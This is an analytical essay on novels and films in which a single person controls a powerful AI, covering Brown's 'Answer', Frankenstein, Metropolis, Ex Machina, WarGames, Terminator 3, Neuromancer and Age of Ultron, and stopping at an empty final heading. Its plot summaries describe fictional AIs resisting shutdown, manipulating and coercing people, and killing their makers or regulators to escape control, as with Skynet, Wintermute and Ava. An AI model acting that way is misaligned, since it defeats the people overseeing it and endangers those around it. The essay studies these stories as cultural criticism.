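# One person in control of a powerful AI: how novels and films tell the story, and what it shows about public fears

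## The plot and where it came from

In many science fiction novels and films, one person controls an artificial intelligence (AI) that could remake the world. That person throws a switch, speaks a password or gives an order, and nobody can undo the result. The plot is older than the computer. Its main ingredients appear in a second-century Greek satire and in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, and by the 1950s writers were applying it to electronic machines. Such stories are poor forecasts, but Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) argue in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* that they are valuable as a guide to how the public imagines AI.

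In everyday use, "AI" includes many systems too ordinary to build a plot around. *Scary Robots*, a paper on public responses to AI, gave its survey respondents a definition that included any computer system that recognises speech or translates between languages. *Advanced AI* is a much narrower term for a machine, real or invented, capable of changing the course of a whole society. *Deployment* means putting an AI system into use in the world, as opposed to building or testing it. Those stages can be years apart in life, but a fictional machine often goes from being built to holding power within a single scene. The *single controller* is the one character who can start, command or stop the AI without anyone else's consent. The *starting act* is the single action, such as flipping a switch, entering a password or giving an order, after which the AI is loose or in charge.

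Stories that begin this way differ in where the danger lies. In an *uprising story*, the AI stops obeying and takes power itself. In an *owner story*, the AI keeps obeying, and the danger is the person it obeys. In a *guardian story*, one trusted person ends the danger by taking control of the AI or destroying that control.

Cave and Dihal (2019) draw a similar line between uprisings and owners in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and grouped what they found into four pairs, each made up of a hope and a matching fear linked by the idea of control. One pair sets "dominance", the hope that AI will bring power over other people, against "uprising", the fear that it will turn on humanity. Dominance is a hope only for whoever controls the AI. An owner story shows how that prospect looks to everyone else, and it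 doesn't need a rebellion. The line between owners and guardians is thinner, because a guardian who takes control is an owner the audience trusts.

### A complete example: "Answer"

The American writer Fredric Brown told the whole plot in about 250 words in *Answer* (1954). Dwar Ev solders the last connection in front of a dozen television cameras. The switch beside him will join the computers of ninety-six billion inhabited planets into one calculator that holds the knowledge of every galaxy. Dwar Reyn addresses an audience of trillions and gives the word, and Dwar Ev throws the switch. Dwar Reyn then asks whether there is a God, a question no single machine has been able to answer. "Yes, now there is a God," the machine replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning from a clear sky strikes him down and fuses it shut.

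*Answer* first appeared in September 1954 in the collection *Angels and Spaceships*. It is short enough to show the plot's four parts one at a time: the person, the act, the loss of any way to undo it, and the outcome.

The person in control is Dwar Ev, who throws the switch. He does not act entirely alone, because Dwar Reyn presides over the ceremony and gives the cue. Brown lets the trillions watch, but nobody outside the pair has a say, and no character asks whether they should do it.

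The act is throwing the switch, which connects every planet at once. Brown includes no testing. Only a short speech separates the final soldering from full deployment, and nobody asks the machine anything until it is running. The plot depends on this, because a cautious engineer would have connected a few planets first and put the question to that smaller network.

For a few seconds the act still looks reversible. The switch that turned the machine on would presumably turn it off, and Dwar Ev goes for it immediately. But he only realizes he wants the machine off when he hears its answer, and by then it is strong enough to stop him. Brown never explains how a calculator can control lightning, and the joke is that the machine has a god's weapon rather than a computer's.

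"Answer" is a very compressed uprising story, because it ends with the machine ruling instead of its builders. The machine obeys once, by answering, and its answer makes clear that it will not obey again. If it had asked Dwar Reyn for his orders instead, this would be an owner story, even though the person and the act would be the same and the switch could still have fused. Uprising stories and owner stories are therefore easy to confuse from their opening scenes.

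### The apprentice and the solitary maker

The story of a man who starts something he cannot stop is more than eighteen centuries old. Lucian of Samosata, a satirist who wrote in Greek, told it in *Lover of Lies* in about the 160s CE. In the translation adapted by Harland (2022) in *Egyptian wisdom*, the philosopher Eukrates recalls travelling through Egypt with Pankrates, a holy man who could dress a broom or a pestle, speak a spell over it and send it to draw water and cook dinner. Pankrates would not teach him the spell, so Eukrates stood in a dark place and overheard its three syllables. The next day, while Pankrates was at the market, Eukrates tried the spell on a pestle, which fetched water and kept fetching it. He cut the pestle in two with an axe, but then both halves carried water. Pankrates came back, turned them into wood again and left his pupil without a word. When a listener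 remarks that Eukrates must still know how to do it, he replies that he knows "only half way".

Lucian meant the tale as an example of the nonsense that credulous old men tell. His sceptic, Tychiades, objects, much as a critic might today, that young people are in the room and that stories like this will stay with them all their lives and leave them frightened of every noise.

Goethe retold the story in 1797 as a ballad, *Der Zauberlehrling*, and changed the apprentice's mistake. Eukrates never learned the word that stops the work. Goethe's apprentice has studied his master's words and methods and is confident that he can work wonders too, but when the bath is full he finds that he has forgotten the word. Using an axe makes matters worse, as it did for Eukrates. Then the old sorcerer comes home, sends the brooms back to their corner, and says that only the master may summon such spirits.

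The broom doesn't rebel in either version. It carries out the first order too thoroughly and ignores the second, but it has no plans of its own. Neither writer concludes that nobody should own such a servant. In both versions, the trouble starts when the wrong person gives the order and ends when the right person returns, so the tale is a small guardian story as well as a warning. Goethe's ending, at least, is reassuring, though some readers remember only the flood.

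The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the fable to real computers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He pointed to programs that learned checkers and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He argued that because a machine acts faster than its operator can follow, an operator with a working off switch may not realize until too late that it should be used. Wiener remarked that the apprentice might have drowned if he had needed to look up the stopping spell in his master's library. Similarly, he wrote, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

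Wiener also thought it quite possible that learning machines would come to program "the pushing of the button" in a future war. Such machines would have to train on war games, and if the rules of the game did not match what a country really wanted, they might win on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that if a machine's action is "so fast and irrevocable" that no one can step in, its users had better be sure they have given it the purpose they truly desire. This is a much more ordinary way to lose control than the one in Brown's story, because nothing has to fuse the switch and the machine need not want anything.

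The figure who makes something new, alone and in secret, rather than borrowing someone else's magic as the apprentice does, owes most to Shelley's *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818). Victor Frankenstein, a student at Ingolstadt, discovers how to give life to dead matter and tells nobody; he calls it "one secret which I alone possessed". He spends nearly two years trying to create a living being in an isolated room at the top of the house, and stops writing to his family. He imagines a new species that will bless him as its creator. One November night he brings the body to life, sees it open one eye, and runs out of the room.

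Victor is an odd fit for the controller in this four-part plot, because he alone can perform the starting act but never gives the creature an order. The way back closes because he abandons what he has made. He spends the night in the courtyard and the early morning walking the streets, and when he returns to his room the creature has gone. He is relieved to find the room empty and says nothing about the creature to the friend who has just arrived. By this point his secrecy has caused harm twice, first because nobody could talk him out of the act and then because nobody else knows the creature is at large.

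It is debatable whether Shelley's subject is the danger of making such a being at all. In the University of Oxford's *Frankenstein by Mary Shelley*, Karen O'Brien treats the novel as a tale of loneliness and remorse as much as of reckless science. Victor's work cuts him off from other people, and the creature blames its violence on being an outcast. On this reading, the outcome might have been different if Victor had stayed with the creature. The popular version of the story mostly leaves this out. The first edition, published without Shelley's name, sold 500 copies, and stage adaptations in the 1820s made the story more famous.

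Shelley's creature takes revenge on one man's family and friends. Open revolt by a whole class of artificial beings came later, in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920). The play introduced the word "robot", though its robots are biological workers, not machines.

In the best-known versions since then, most of them in English, the person in control has roughly matched whoever was building powerful machines at the time. Victor Frankenstein is a lone researcher, and Dwar Ev is a technician at a public ceremony. During the Cold War, control passed to the state, as with the defence computer of *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), and in more recent films the person in control is more often the head of a company. The sequence is loose, since a rich owner appears almost from the start of AI on screen. *Untold AI* (Noessel, 2018), a study of AI in films and television from 1927 to 2018, describes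 the German silent film *Metropolis* (1927) as the story of an oligarch who has a scientist build a robot double of a woman named Maria, for use against the working poor. By *Ex Machina* (2014), the tycoon himself builds the humanlike robots he keeps.

### What kinds of AI fiction contains

Most AI characters are very different from Brown's calculator. Osawa and colleagues worked with seven experts from the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, an association of authors, critics, translators and researchers, to choose 115 fictional AIs from works that appeared between 1912 and 2019. They scored each AI on traits such as consciousness, command of language, range of abilities, human shape and connection to a network. They then used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups items with similar scores, and found four types.

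| Type | Number | Character | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 46 | Talks, thinks and looks much like a person | Atom in *Astro Boy* |
| Buddy | 26 | Conscious, but shaped like a tool or vehicle; works alongside people | HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* |
| Infrastructure | 25 | Networked and versatile; often runs facilities | Skynet in *The Terminator* |
| Machine | 18 | Narrow, inflexible and barely conscious | Robot Mother in "The Mechanical Mice" |

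The infrastructure type comes closest to advanced AI, and it makes up little more than a fifth of the sample. Every work in that group dates from 1970 or later, beginning with Shin'ichi Hoshi's *Voice Net*, in which the AI runs over telephone lines. Osawa and colleagues plausibly connect the date with the development of computers and telecommunications. It must also depend in part on which works the experts picked, because Brown's "Answer", published sixteen years before *Voice Net*, describes a network of all the computers in the universe.

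The study cannot show how often a single person controls the AI. Osawa and colleagues tried to score how many people or organisations helped create each AI, but decided that the trait did not suit a numerical scale.

They asked for works with a significant social impact, and included lesser-known ones only where the AI was unusual. Critics and historians choose works in much the same way, though less formally, so famous works are heavily overrepresented in the evidence. Stories with drastic endings are probably more likely to become famous, because a switch that fuses shut is easier to remember than a committee that postpones a launch. Noessel compared the lessons of screen stories with the recommendations in published manifestos on AI, and counted 29 recommendations that no film or programme in his survey reflected.

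Most of the novels and films that scholars cite for the single-controller plot are in English, which further limits the evidence. *Scary Robots* also presents Cave and Dihal's set of hopes and fears as a scheme for Anglophone Western narratives. Osawa and colleagues' sample is a partial exception, with 55 works from Japan, 52 from the United States and three from Britain. They warn that it may reflect a Japanese cultural background and that other countries may show different patterns.

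## Who the person in control is

In "Answer", Dwar Ev both builds the machine and throws the switch, and Brown never mentions who paid for it. Longer stories have room to divide these tasks among several characters. In English-language novels and films, the single controller tends to hold one of four roles. The maker designs or builds the machine. The owner pays for it and expects to decide what it is for. The officer neither built it nor paid for it, but has the rank to put it into service. The intruder has no official connection to the machine and reaches it through luck or curiosity, much as Lucian's Eukrates learned half a spell by eavesdropping.

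The explanation of what goes wrong depends on the person's role. A maker is often too proud of the work to stop, or too secretive for anyone to stop him. An owner wants something that other people would refuse him. An officer can blame his orders, and an intruder can blame whoever failed to secure the system. One character may hold two roles, which removes a safeguard, because a maker who needs somebody else's money, or an owner who needs somebody else's skill, has to deal with at least one person who could say no.

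### Two men in *Metropolis*, one in *Ex Machina*

In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), the robot's maker and the city's owner are different people. The city's workers live underground, and its rich live in towers above them. *From Mary Shelley to Netflix*, an article on how European culture presents neuroscience and neurotechnology to the public, identifies Joh Fredersen as the owner and likens the inventor Rotwang to the "archetypal mad scientist". Rotwang builds the robot to replace Hel, a woman he loved, who married Fredersen and died giving birth to his son. Fredersen orders him to make it a double of Maria instead, because the workers trust her and he wants to ruin her influence over them.

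*Metropolis* is an owner story in which Fredersen, the man who commissioned the robot, is wrong about whom it obeys. He rules the city but can't work the robot. Rotwang can, and he means to use it against Fredersen, who took Hel from him. The robot urges the workers to wreck the city's machinery, which floods their own homes. Either man could have ended the scheme by refusing his part in it, but Rotwang hides his purpose and Fredersen doesn't ask about it.

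In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), one man is both the owner and the inventor. Nathan Bateman runs Blue Book, a fictional search engine company, and builds his robots in private. Cave, Dihal and colleagues (2023) use him as a case study in *Who Makes AI?*, a University of Cambridge study of the scientists in AI films. They argue that his wealth and genius place him outside the constraints of ordinary social norms. His fortune pays for a secluded house that only a helicopter can reach. He programs his robots with data that Blue Book has gathered illegally, and he forces the female ones to serve him sexually. Fredersen needed Rotwang, but Nathan has arranged his life so that no colleague, investor or official is in a position to object. The only outsider is Caleb, a young employee whom Nathan brings in, on his own terms, to test a robot named Ava.

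The same isolation leaves Nathan without help, and the plot would not work if a second engineer had a key. While Nathan is drunk, Caleb takes his keycard and changes how the locks work, and no other staff are in the house to notice. Ava kills Nathan and walks out, leaving Caleb locked inside.

Nathan has a forerunner in Eldon Tyrell of *Blade Runner* (1982), whose corporation manufactures artificial people called replicants. *The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) describes the company as running its business from a huge pyramid overlooking the city. When the replicants want longer lives, they go to Tyrell as both the head of the firm and their maker. Unlike Nathan, Tyrell relies on outside specialists, including one who designs only eyes.

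### Officers and intruders

*WarGames* (1983) has both an officer and an intruder, and the officer's refusal to launch makes the intruder dangerous. The film opens in a missile silo, where an officer will not turn his key on what he believes is a real launch order. The order is a drill, and so many crews fail it that officials replace the men in the silos with a computer. David Lightman, a high-school student looking for unreleased computer games, then dials into that computer and starts what he thinks is a game.

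Lightman has no rank or grudge, and audiences forgive him easily. The film is more critical of the officials, who saw that some officers would hesitate before killing millions of people and treated that hesitation as an equipment fault. Few films in this tradition show a human check so clearly, or show anyone removing it for such businesslike reasons.

An officer's superiors give him control and can take it back, so a writer who wants him to act alone usually has to supply an emergency. In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), an air force general puts Skynet in charge of the military's networks because a computer virus is spreading and his superiors want it gone. He is frightened and in a hurry, which makes him more ordinary than Rotwang in *Metropolis* or Nathan in *Ex Machina*.

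Government and the military take up a fairly small part of the story in AI films, at least as measured by plot synopses. Peiro and colleagues collected synopses of 113 films from the Internet Movie Database and used software to sort passages into six groups by shared vocabulary. The smallest group, at about 8 percent of the text that the software could classify, had words such as "president", "soviet", "secretary" and "military", and it included *WarGames* and *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. The largest, at 27 percent, had words such as "shoot", "gun", "run" and "truck", and came mostly from the *Terminator* films. These are shares of text, not of films, and chases take longer to summarise than official orders.

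The same study also mapped the groups along two axes. One runs from stories about individuals to stories about systems, and accounted for 32 percent of the variation in the text. The other runs from AI that helps humanity to AI that harms it, and accounted for 26 percent. The synopses therefore differ slightly more in whether they concern an individual or a system than in whether the AI is good or bad. "Individual" covers robots as well as people, so we can learn little about human controllers from this result.

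### How common the lone genius is

The best-known maker is a brilliant man who works alone, like Victor Frankenstein. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers in science fiction films, links the "mad scientist" to a belief that scientists work "alone and in isolated laboratories", and traces the figure back to medieval pictures of alchemists who worked in secret.

An essay on John Menick's website looks at the person in control in stories about thinking computers, which it treats as stories about loneliness as much as intelligence. In *Demon Seed* (1977), the scientist abandons his wife for his machine. Charles Forbin is the only person inside the vast computer Colossus when the audience first meets him. Robert Harris's novel *The Fear Index* (2011) moves the character into finance, as a physicist whose hedge fund earns returns of 83 percent from software he does not understand well enough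 to fear. The essay begins and ends with an imaginary film built from the genre's conventions. At first the scientist has assistants, and politicians stand around him wondering whether they have spent public money well. By the end he has sent the assistants away and turns the switch alone. This fits many of these characters, who have a staff until someone might disagree with them.

Cave and colleagues provide the best count of AI makers in film. They began with 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020, chosen for their earnings or prizes, and found AI in 142. They identified 116 makers in 86 of those films. Of these makers, 88 are men, seven are women, and 21 are robots, aliens, animals, AIs and corporations, which the researchers classed as male or female by their character or their leader.

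| What the films show | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| No identifiable maker | 56 | 142 films with AI |
| AI made by a corporation | 32 | 86 films with a maker |
| A corporation, with no individual scientist in charge | 10 | 32 films with a corporate maker |
| AI made by a military organisation | 10 | 86 films with a maker |
| A maker coded as a genius | 38 | 116 makers |
| A maker coded as a child prodigy | 14 | 116 makers |

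Geniuses are common but still a minority, making up 33 percent of all makers and about 36 percent if corporations are excluded. Of the 38 geniuses, 37 are male, and the one female genius is among only nine female makers of any kind. On-screen makers are 92 percent male, compared with 78 percent of the real AI workforce at the time of the study.

The published figures do not directly measure how often makers work alone, but an average of about 1.3 makers per film suggests that most of these films show only one. By that rough test, lone makers are more typical than lone geniuses, and many solitary inventors on screen are merely competent.

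Corporations make the AI in more than a third of the films where it has a maker, and in ten films nobody in particular is in charge of it. *Alien* (1979) shows that a story can work well without a visible person in control. The company that owns the spaceship has ordered its computer to bring back a deadly creature and treat the crew as expendable, but no executive ever appears on screen. *Metaphors of symbiosis* (Molesworth and colleagues, 2025) examines 15 popular science fiction films for the part management plays when a police force or a space mission depends on advanced AI. One person may still control a corporation's AI, since almost every company in the Cambridge sample has a man at the top, and a chief executive may not need anyone's consent.

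In the 56 films with no identifiable maker, the AI already exists when the story begins, or comes from people who never matter to the plot. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* noticed the same gap. When asked about common AI stories, they mentioned evil machines, aliens and "invisible programmers".

All of these figures describe makers, who don't always control what they make. Cave and colleagues measured how films present the gender of AI scientists, so they had no reason to record who could give the machine orders. Such a count would include Rotwang because he builds the robot, but it would leave out Fredersen, who commissions it, the general in *Terminator 3* and the teenager in *WarGames*, because they aren't scientists. Like Osawa and colleagues' sample, the count therefore can't show how often a single person is in control.

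Even a character included in the count can have more control than her status in the film suggests. In *Transcendence* (2014), Evelyn Caster introduces her husband Will at a public lecture, and a fan asks for his autograph while ignoring her. Cave and colleagues use the scene as an example of a female scientist in a lesser role. But she rebuilds his AI system to hold his uploaded mind, and at the end she gives her life to shut it down.

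A minority of characters can still dominate how people remember a genre. The University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI* reports the researchers' view that *Iron Man* and *Ex Machina* encourage people to see AI as the product of lone male geniuses. Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man*, has reached a far larger audience than most of the other 115 makers. A count that weights every maker equally doesn't reflect that difference.

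### Why writers settle on one person

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci offered a general explanation in Scientific American's *The Real Reason Fans Hate the Last Season of Game of Thrones*. She distinguished psychological storytelling, which explains events by what goes on inside individual characters, from sociological storytelling, which explains them by the institutions and incentives around those characters. Hollywood, she argued, mostly tells the psychological kind. The film-maker Rory Kelly argued on David Bordwell's website on cinema (2016) that since the 1960s, the character arc, in which a person changes over the course of the story, has become almost compulsory in Hollywood films. It is hard to write such an arc for a committee, even though a committee can change its mind.

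There is a practical reason too. *Imagining Artificial Intelligence as Sentient Synthetic Anthropomorphs* (Kidd, 2023), a thesis on American and British film and television, cites the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which says screen robots look so human because film and television need actors to perform human emotions with their bodies. The point also applies to the people around the machine. Colossus fills a mountain, and an audience can't read its expression, so the camera spends much of its time on Forbin's face.

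Putting one person in control also gives the story a motive that viewers grasp at once. In 19 of the Cambridge films, a male maker builds a humanlike AI to satisfy a wish of his own. The researchers found nine cases of a man replacing someone he had lost, as Rotwang tries to do, five of a man making an ideal lover, and six of a man copying himself. Viewers need no technical explanation of grief or vanity, but a company's reasons for releasing a product early, such as a competitor's schedule or a promise to investors, would take several scenes to set up and would not interest most viewers.

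The person in control usually has a flawed motive, which shows viewers whom to blame. *The Skynet Fallacy*, a commentator's newsletter essay, complains that cinema "reaches reflexively for singular minds and decisive moments", and that the endings of stories teach audiences whom to blame. The essay presents no evidence about audiences, but its description of the films is fair. Nathan's death feels like a judgment on him, and it would be much harder to dramatize one on his company's shareholders, though they presumably wanted the robots too.

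Blaming the trouble on one man's character has a political drawback, because it makes a better man the obvious remedy, as in Goethe's ballad. In a sociological version, the question would be whether a decent person in Nathan's position, with the same money and privacy, would have behaved much better. The first scene of *WarGames* comes close to this. The officer in the silo bravely refuses to launch, but it makes no difference because officials replace him with a machine that cannot disobey.

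### Whether the machine is only a device

If the single controller is largely a convenience for writers, the plot may be worthless as a warning. Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who analyses science fiction, made the fullest case for a similar view in a 2021 article, *Artificial intelligence in fiction*. As Kidd quotes it, films often show AI as humanlike or autonomous "regardless of the actual technological limitations". Hermann traced this to two old motifs, the desire to create a living, thinking creature and the fear that it will outgrow and dominate its creators. The drama requires a powerful, humanlike machine, so anyone who treats the result as a forecast is learning about drama rather than the future of AI.

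Hermann had already set out the practical danger in *Terminator won't save us* (2018), an essay for the German research institute HIIG. She wrote that fictional AI must become "almighty, magical or mystical" to carry such stories, whereas real AI was a tool for jobs such as translation, logistics and recruitment. Her example of a real risk was predictive policing in the United States, where software trained on past records directs police towards the groups they had already singled out. No one person deliberately sets off the harm in that example, so a viewer expecting a villain like Rotwang would miss it. In *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), Hermann read *Ex Machina* as a film about suppression and deception. Heffernan (2023) goes further in *Orga is not Mecha*, arguing that literal readings of AI fiction are damaging the world and that the idea of AI as a threat to human existence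 originated in fiction.

Part of this argument is now out of date, because the gap between versatile fictional machines and narrow real ones has shrunk a great deal since 2018. Companies now sell general-purpose systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves. An idea that begins in fiction can also turn out to be right. Hermann's main point still holds, because it is about why writers make their choices. Writers use the sealed room and the single switch to create suspense, and they would do so however capable real AI became.

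Fiction may be more useful to people who look beyond the famous films. Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023) share Hermann's complaint that the killer robot is far removed from the questions policymakers face, so they looked for better stories. In *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?*, they analysed almost 100 recent works of science fiction, alongside expert interviews and a workshop, to find themes relevant to AI policy in the near future.

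A dramatic device can express a political worry without being a realistic machine. Viewers don't have to believe in Rotwang's robot to recognise a ruler who uses an impostor to discredit a popular leader. Hermann largely accepts this. In *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024), she describes Skynet and the machine ruler of the *Matrix* films as expressions of anxiety about oppressive systems of government that allow no dissent. She also points to the 2020 television adaptation of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which replaces the novel's human world government with an AI called Indra. So she and her critics agree that these films can be about power. Her warning concerns viewers who take the machine literally, and it applies much less to those who notice whose orders the machine is following.

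The Huxley adaptation also puts a machine in place of the novel's human rulers, who can explain themselves and take the blame. This makes it harder to ask who benefits. Uprising stories in general run this risk, because an independent machine has no owner for the audience to question. Valdivia Alonso (2026), in *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, examined nine widely seen films and found that those about AI rebellion tend to present AI as an independent general intelligence, in plots with a lot of violence.

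The political message is not always a warning against concentrated control. In *AI at war on screen* (2026), Valdivia Alonso studied popular films about AI in wars and their aftermath as a source of public ideas about authority, without claiming that they predict anything. The films commonly end with order restored by hiding some of what happened from the public. In his reading, this makes certain kinds of exceptional rule seem plausible.

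## The act that starts the machine

The characters who start the machine hold very different positions, but the act itself is usually small. In scenes from well-known English-language works, a general gives an order, an heiress speaks a word, two scientists leave a program running during a party, and a teenager picks a game from a list. Each act takes less time than the characters would need to work out what it means. The scenes differ a good deal in how much the person knows and in whether anyone else could have objected.

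### An order: *Terminator 3*

In *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003), Lieutenant General Robert Brewster supervises the building of Skynet. He is reluctant to switch it on because it would control the country's uncrewed weapons and nuclear missiles. After a computer virus reaches military networks, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, presses him to act. Brewster warns him that once they connect Skynet, it will control the military. The chairman asks whether Brewster will control Skynet. Brewster says yes, and the chairman tells him to do it.

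Brewster understands what he is handing over, but he doesn't realize that the virus is Skynet. It became self-aware on the civilian network and has created the emergency that persuades its owners to connect it to everything else. According to the timeline in the Terminator Wiki, a fan encyclopedia, Skynet goes online at 5:18 p.m. and launches the missiles exactly an hour later.

Two people could have stopped this, but each relies on the other. The chairman doesn't understand the system, so he takes Brewster's word that someone will control it. Brewster has doubts, but the chairman outranks him and wants a solution. The order appears to have two people's approval, but neither has checked anything. John Connor knows what will happen but reaches the building too late to object.

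Nobody can recall the missiles or shut Skynet down. John and Brewster's daughter Kate look for its central computer and learn that it has none, because it is software running on machines all over the world. Brewster's order is less decisive than the scene suggests, because Skynet had already spread before he gave it. Had he refused, he might have kept the weapons out of Skynet's control only until the chairman found a general who would agree.

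### A password: *Neuromancer*

William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) divides the act between people who barely know one another. The wealthy Tessier-Ashpool family owns two AIs, Wintermute and Neuromancer. Wintermute has a built-in urge to merge with Neuromancer, which would free both from their limits. To merge them, somebody must say a password to a jewelled, head-shaped terminal in the family's villa on a space station while a hacker breaks through the software defences. Wintermute can plan almost everything else, but its design prevents it from knowing the password.

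Wintermute therefore has to work through people. It hires a hacker named Case through an ex-soldier, who keeps Case obedient with sacs of slow poison in his blood vessels. Case has to persuade 3Jane, an heir to the family fortune, to say the word. He admits that he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins, and argues only that something will change. She gives in. Gibson never prints the word but describes it as three notes, similar to the three-syllable spell that Lucian's apprentice uses.

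Anyone who reaches a switch can start the machine, but if starting it takes a password, the person who holds the password can easily refuse by staying silent. That makes 3Jane's choice harder to excuse than Brewster's, because he had a superior waiting for an answer.

Gibson also includes a police force, named after the mathematician Alan Turing, whose job is to stop AIs from making themselves smarter. Its agents arrest Case and accuse him of something like a pact with a demon, but within a few pages Wintermute kills them, before they can take him away. A writer who puts a regulator into this plot has to find some way to remove it.

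Nobody can undo the merger, but its results are oddly mild. The new mind tells Case that it has become the entire worldwide computer network. He asks whether it runs the world now and whether it is God, a question much like Dwar Reyn's in "Answer". It replies that things aren't different, and Case goes home and finds work.

### A secret decision: *Age of Ultron*

Expertise makes matters worse in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015). Tony Stark and Bruce Banner find what seems to be an artificial mind inside a captured alien sceptre, and Stark wants to use it to finish Ultron, his design for a peacekeeping AI. He acts partly out of weariness. According to PopMatters' *avengers age of ultron*, the quarrel behind the plot is that Steve Rogers expects the Avengers to go on answering threats for as long as they can, while Stark wants to make the team unnecessary. Stark is also frightened, because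 an enemy has shown him a vision of his friends dead.

Banner asks whether Stark means to keep the plan from the team. Stark does, because the sceptre leaves in three days and he thinks a debate would take too long. Shmoop's study guide *Avengers* quotes the lines that follow, in which Stark refuses to hear that "man was not meant to meddle" and says he sees "a suit of armor around the world". Banner replies that it sounds like a cold world, and then helps him. The guide compares Stark to Icarus, although Icarus risked only his own life.

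The essay on John Menick's website jokes that characters in vampire films always know the rules of vampirism, while nobody in a film about a thinking computer has any idea what will happen next. Stark is an exception. He recites the warning before Banner can, so he has clearly heard it before.

Neither man understands what is in the sceptre, and both know it. Their repeated attempts to combine it with Stark's design fail, so they leave J.A.R.V.I.S., Stark's AI assistant, to continue while they go to a party. Ultron wakes with no human in the room. According to All The Tropes' *Avengers*, J.A.R.V.I.S. is going to warn Stark, but Ultron attacks first. The decision that matters is the earlier one to start work without telling anybody, including the people best placed to object, who are at the party in the same building when Ultron wakes.

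Ultron escapes through the internet and kills many people before the Avengers can destroy him. While he is still at large, Stark persuades Banner to try a second experiment with a new artificial body. Rogers finds out and objects, the team fights, and Thor brings the body to life with a bolt of lightning. The result is the Vision, a benevolent android who helps to defeat Ultron. This complicates the film's lesson, because Stark succeeds by ignoring Rogers, who had the better argument on the evidence he had.

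### An accident: *WarGames*

At the start of *WarGames* (1983), two officers are ordered to launch a missile, which they can do only by turning their keys together. The senior officer wants to telephone someone for confirmation first, and he refuses to turn his key even when his deputy points a pistol at him. The order is a drill, and 22 percent of the crews fail it.

The chief engineer, John McKittrick, proposes handing the missile crews' job to a computer called WOPR. The synopsis on IMDb lists General Beringer of the air force among those who oppose the idea. McKittrick has a case. The two-key rule exists to stop any officer from launching a missile alone, not to let officers decide whether to follow the president's orders, and a threat to retaliate is weaker if a fifth of the crews might not carry it out. But the rule also put two people in every silo who might notice that something was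 wrong. Officials give up that check after a proper discussion, with an objector in the room, before David Lightman dials his first number.

Lightman knows less than anyone in the other three stories. Purdue cyberTAP's *war games and grim warnings* explains that he hunts for an unreleased game by having his computer ring the telephone numbers in a Californian town one after another until another computer answers. Hackers later named this technique "war dialing" after the film. He guesses the password, which is the name of the designer's dead son, and chooses to play Global Thermonuclear War as the Soviet Union. His friend Jennifer is the only other person there, and she thinks it is fun.

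The game continues after Lightman hangs up. When he next reaches the machine, it tells him that it should launch its missiles in 28 hours. In the dialogue on Movie Mistakes, he asks whether this is a game or real, and it answers, "What's the difference?" The essay *Is this a game, or is it real?* quotes Paul Edwards, a historian of Cold War computing, who likened the program to "a game-playing child" that doesn't understand reality and has no stake in it.

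Nobody can simply unplug WOPR, because the missiles will launch if it shuts down. At first, people on the ground prevent a war. Beringer holds back retaliation until he hears from the bases that his screens show under attack, and they report that they are unharmed. The officer in the silo had wanted the same precaution. WOPR then tries to launch the missiles on its own, and it stops only after playing noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games have no winner. Lightman's is the only one of the four acts that leaves the world roughly as it was.

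TCM's *war games* quotes the director, John Badham, warning that the more authority people hand to computers, the more they abdicate, until they no longer know "who's the servant and who's the master". James Hartinger, the general on whom Beringer was modelled, was then head of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. He met the screenwriters in a bar while they were working on the script. One of them, Lawrence Lasker, recalls in Celebs Over 50's *WarGames* (2008), a copy of an oral history from the magazine *Wired*, that Hartinger agreed with their message and told them, "I sleep well at night knowing I'm in charge," which is a reasonable thing for a general to say but is also something Stark could have said.

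### What the button inherits from nuclear war

Skynet and WOPR both threaten the world with nuclear missiles, and much of the menace of the button that starts so many fictional machines comes from its association with the same weapons. In *Power Button* (2018), the historian Rachel Plotnick concentrates on an earlier period, from 1880 to 1925, when electric push buttons spread with a promise of effortless and foolproof control. People used early ones to call servants, so a button stood for command over work that somebody else did out of sight, and the person pressing it didn't need to know how to do that work. This history can explain why a button suggests power, but buttons became associated with the end of the world only later, with nuclear weapons.

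Nuclear missiles supplied that association. A bomber can turn round on the way to its target, but a ballistic missile cannot, and it may arrive within half an hour. American presidents have never had an actual launch button. A president who wants to launch proves his identity with a code and gives an order, which officers pass down to crews with keys. Nobody else has to agree to the order. The imagined button still conveys the president's authority fairly well, because most of the physical safeguards against a lone decision are at the bottom of the chain of command, where McKittrick found them.

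Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) had already shown officials removing people from the decision for the sake of deterrence. The University of Notre Dame's transcript of the film opens with a narrator describing rumours of a secret Soviet "doomsday device". An American general then sends his bombers to attack without permission. If one bomber gets through, the device will automatically wipe out life on the surface of the Earth. It will also go off if anyone tries to disarm it. Its builders wanted a threat that human hesitation could not weaken. McKittrick reasons in much the same way, and switching off WOPR would be fatal, much like disarming the doomsday device.

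The bomb also saves writers from having to explain how software could kill millions of people in an afternoon. In *Age of Ultron*, what remains of J.A.R.V.I.S. keeps changing the launch codes so that Ultron can't use them, and Ultron has to lift a city into the sky and try to drop it instead.

### How companies put real AI into use

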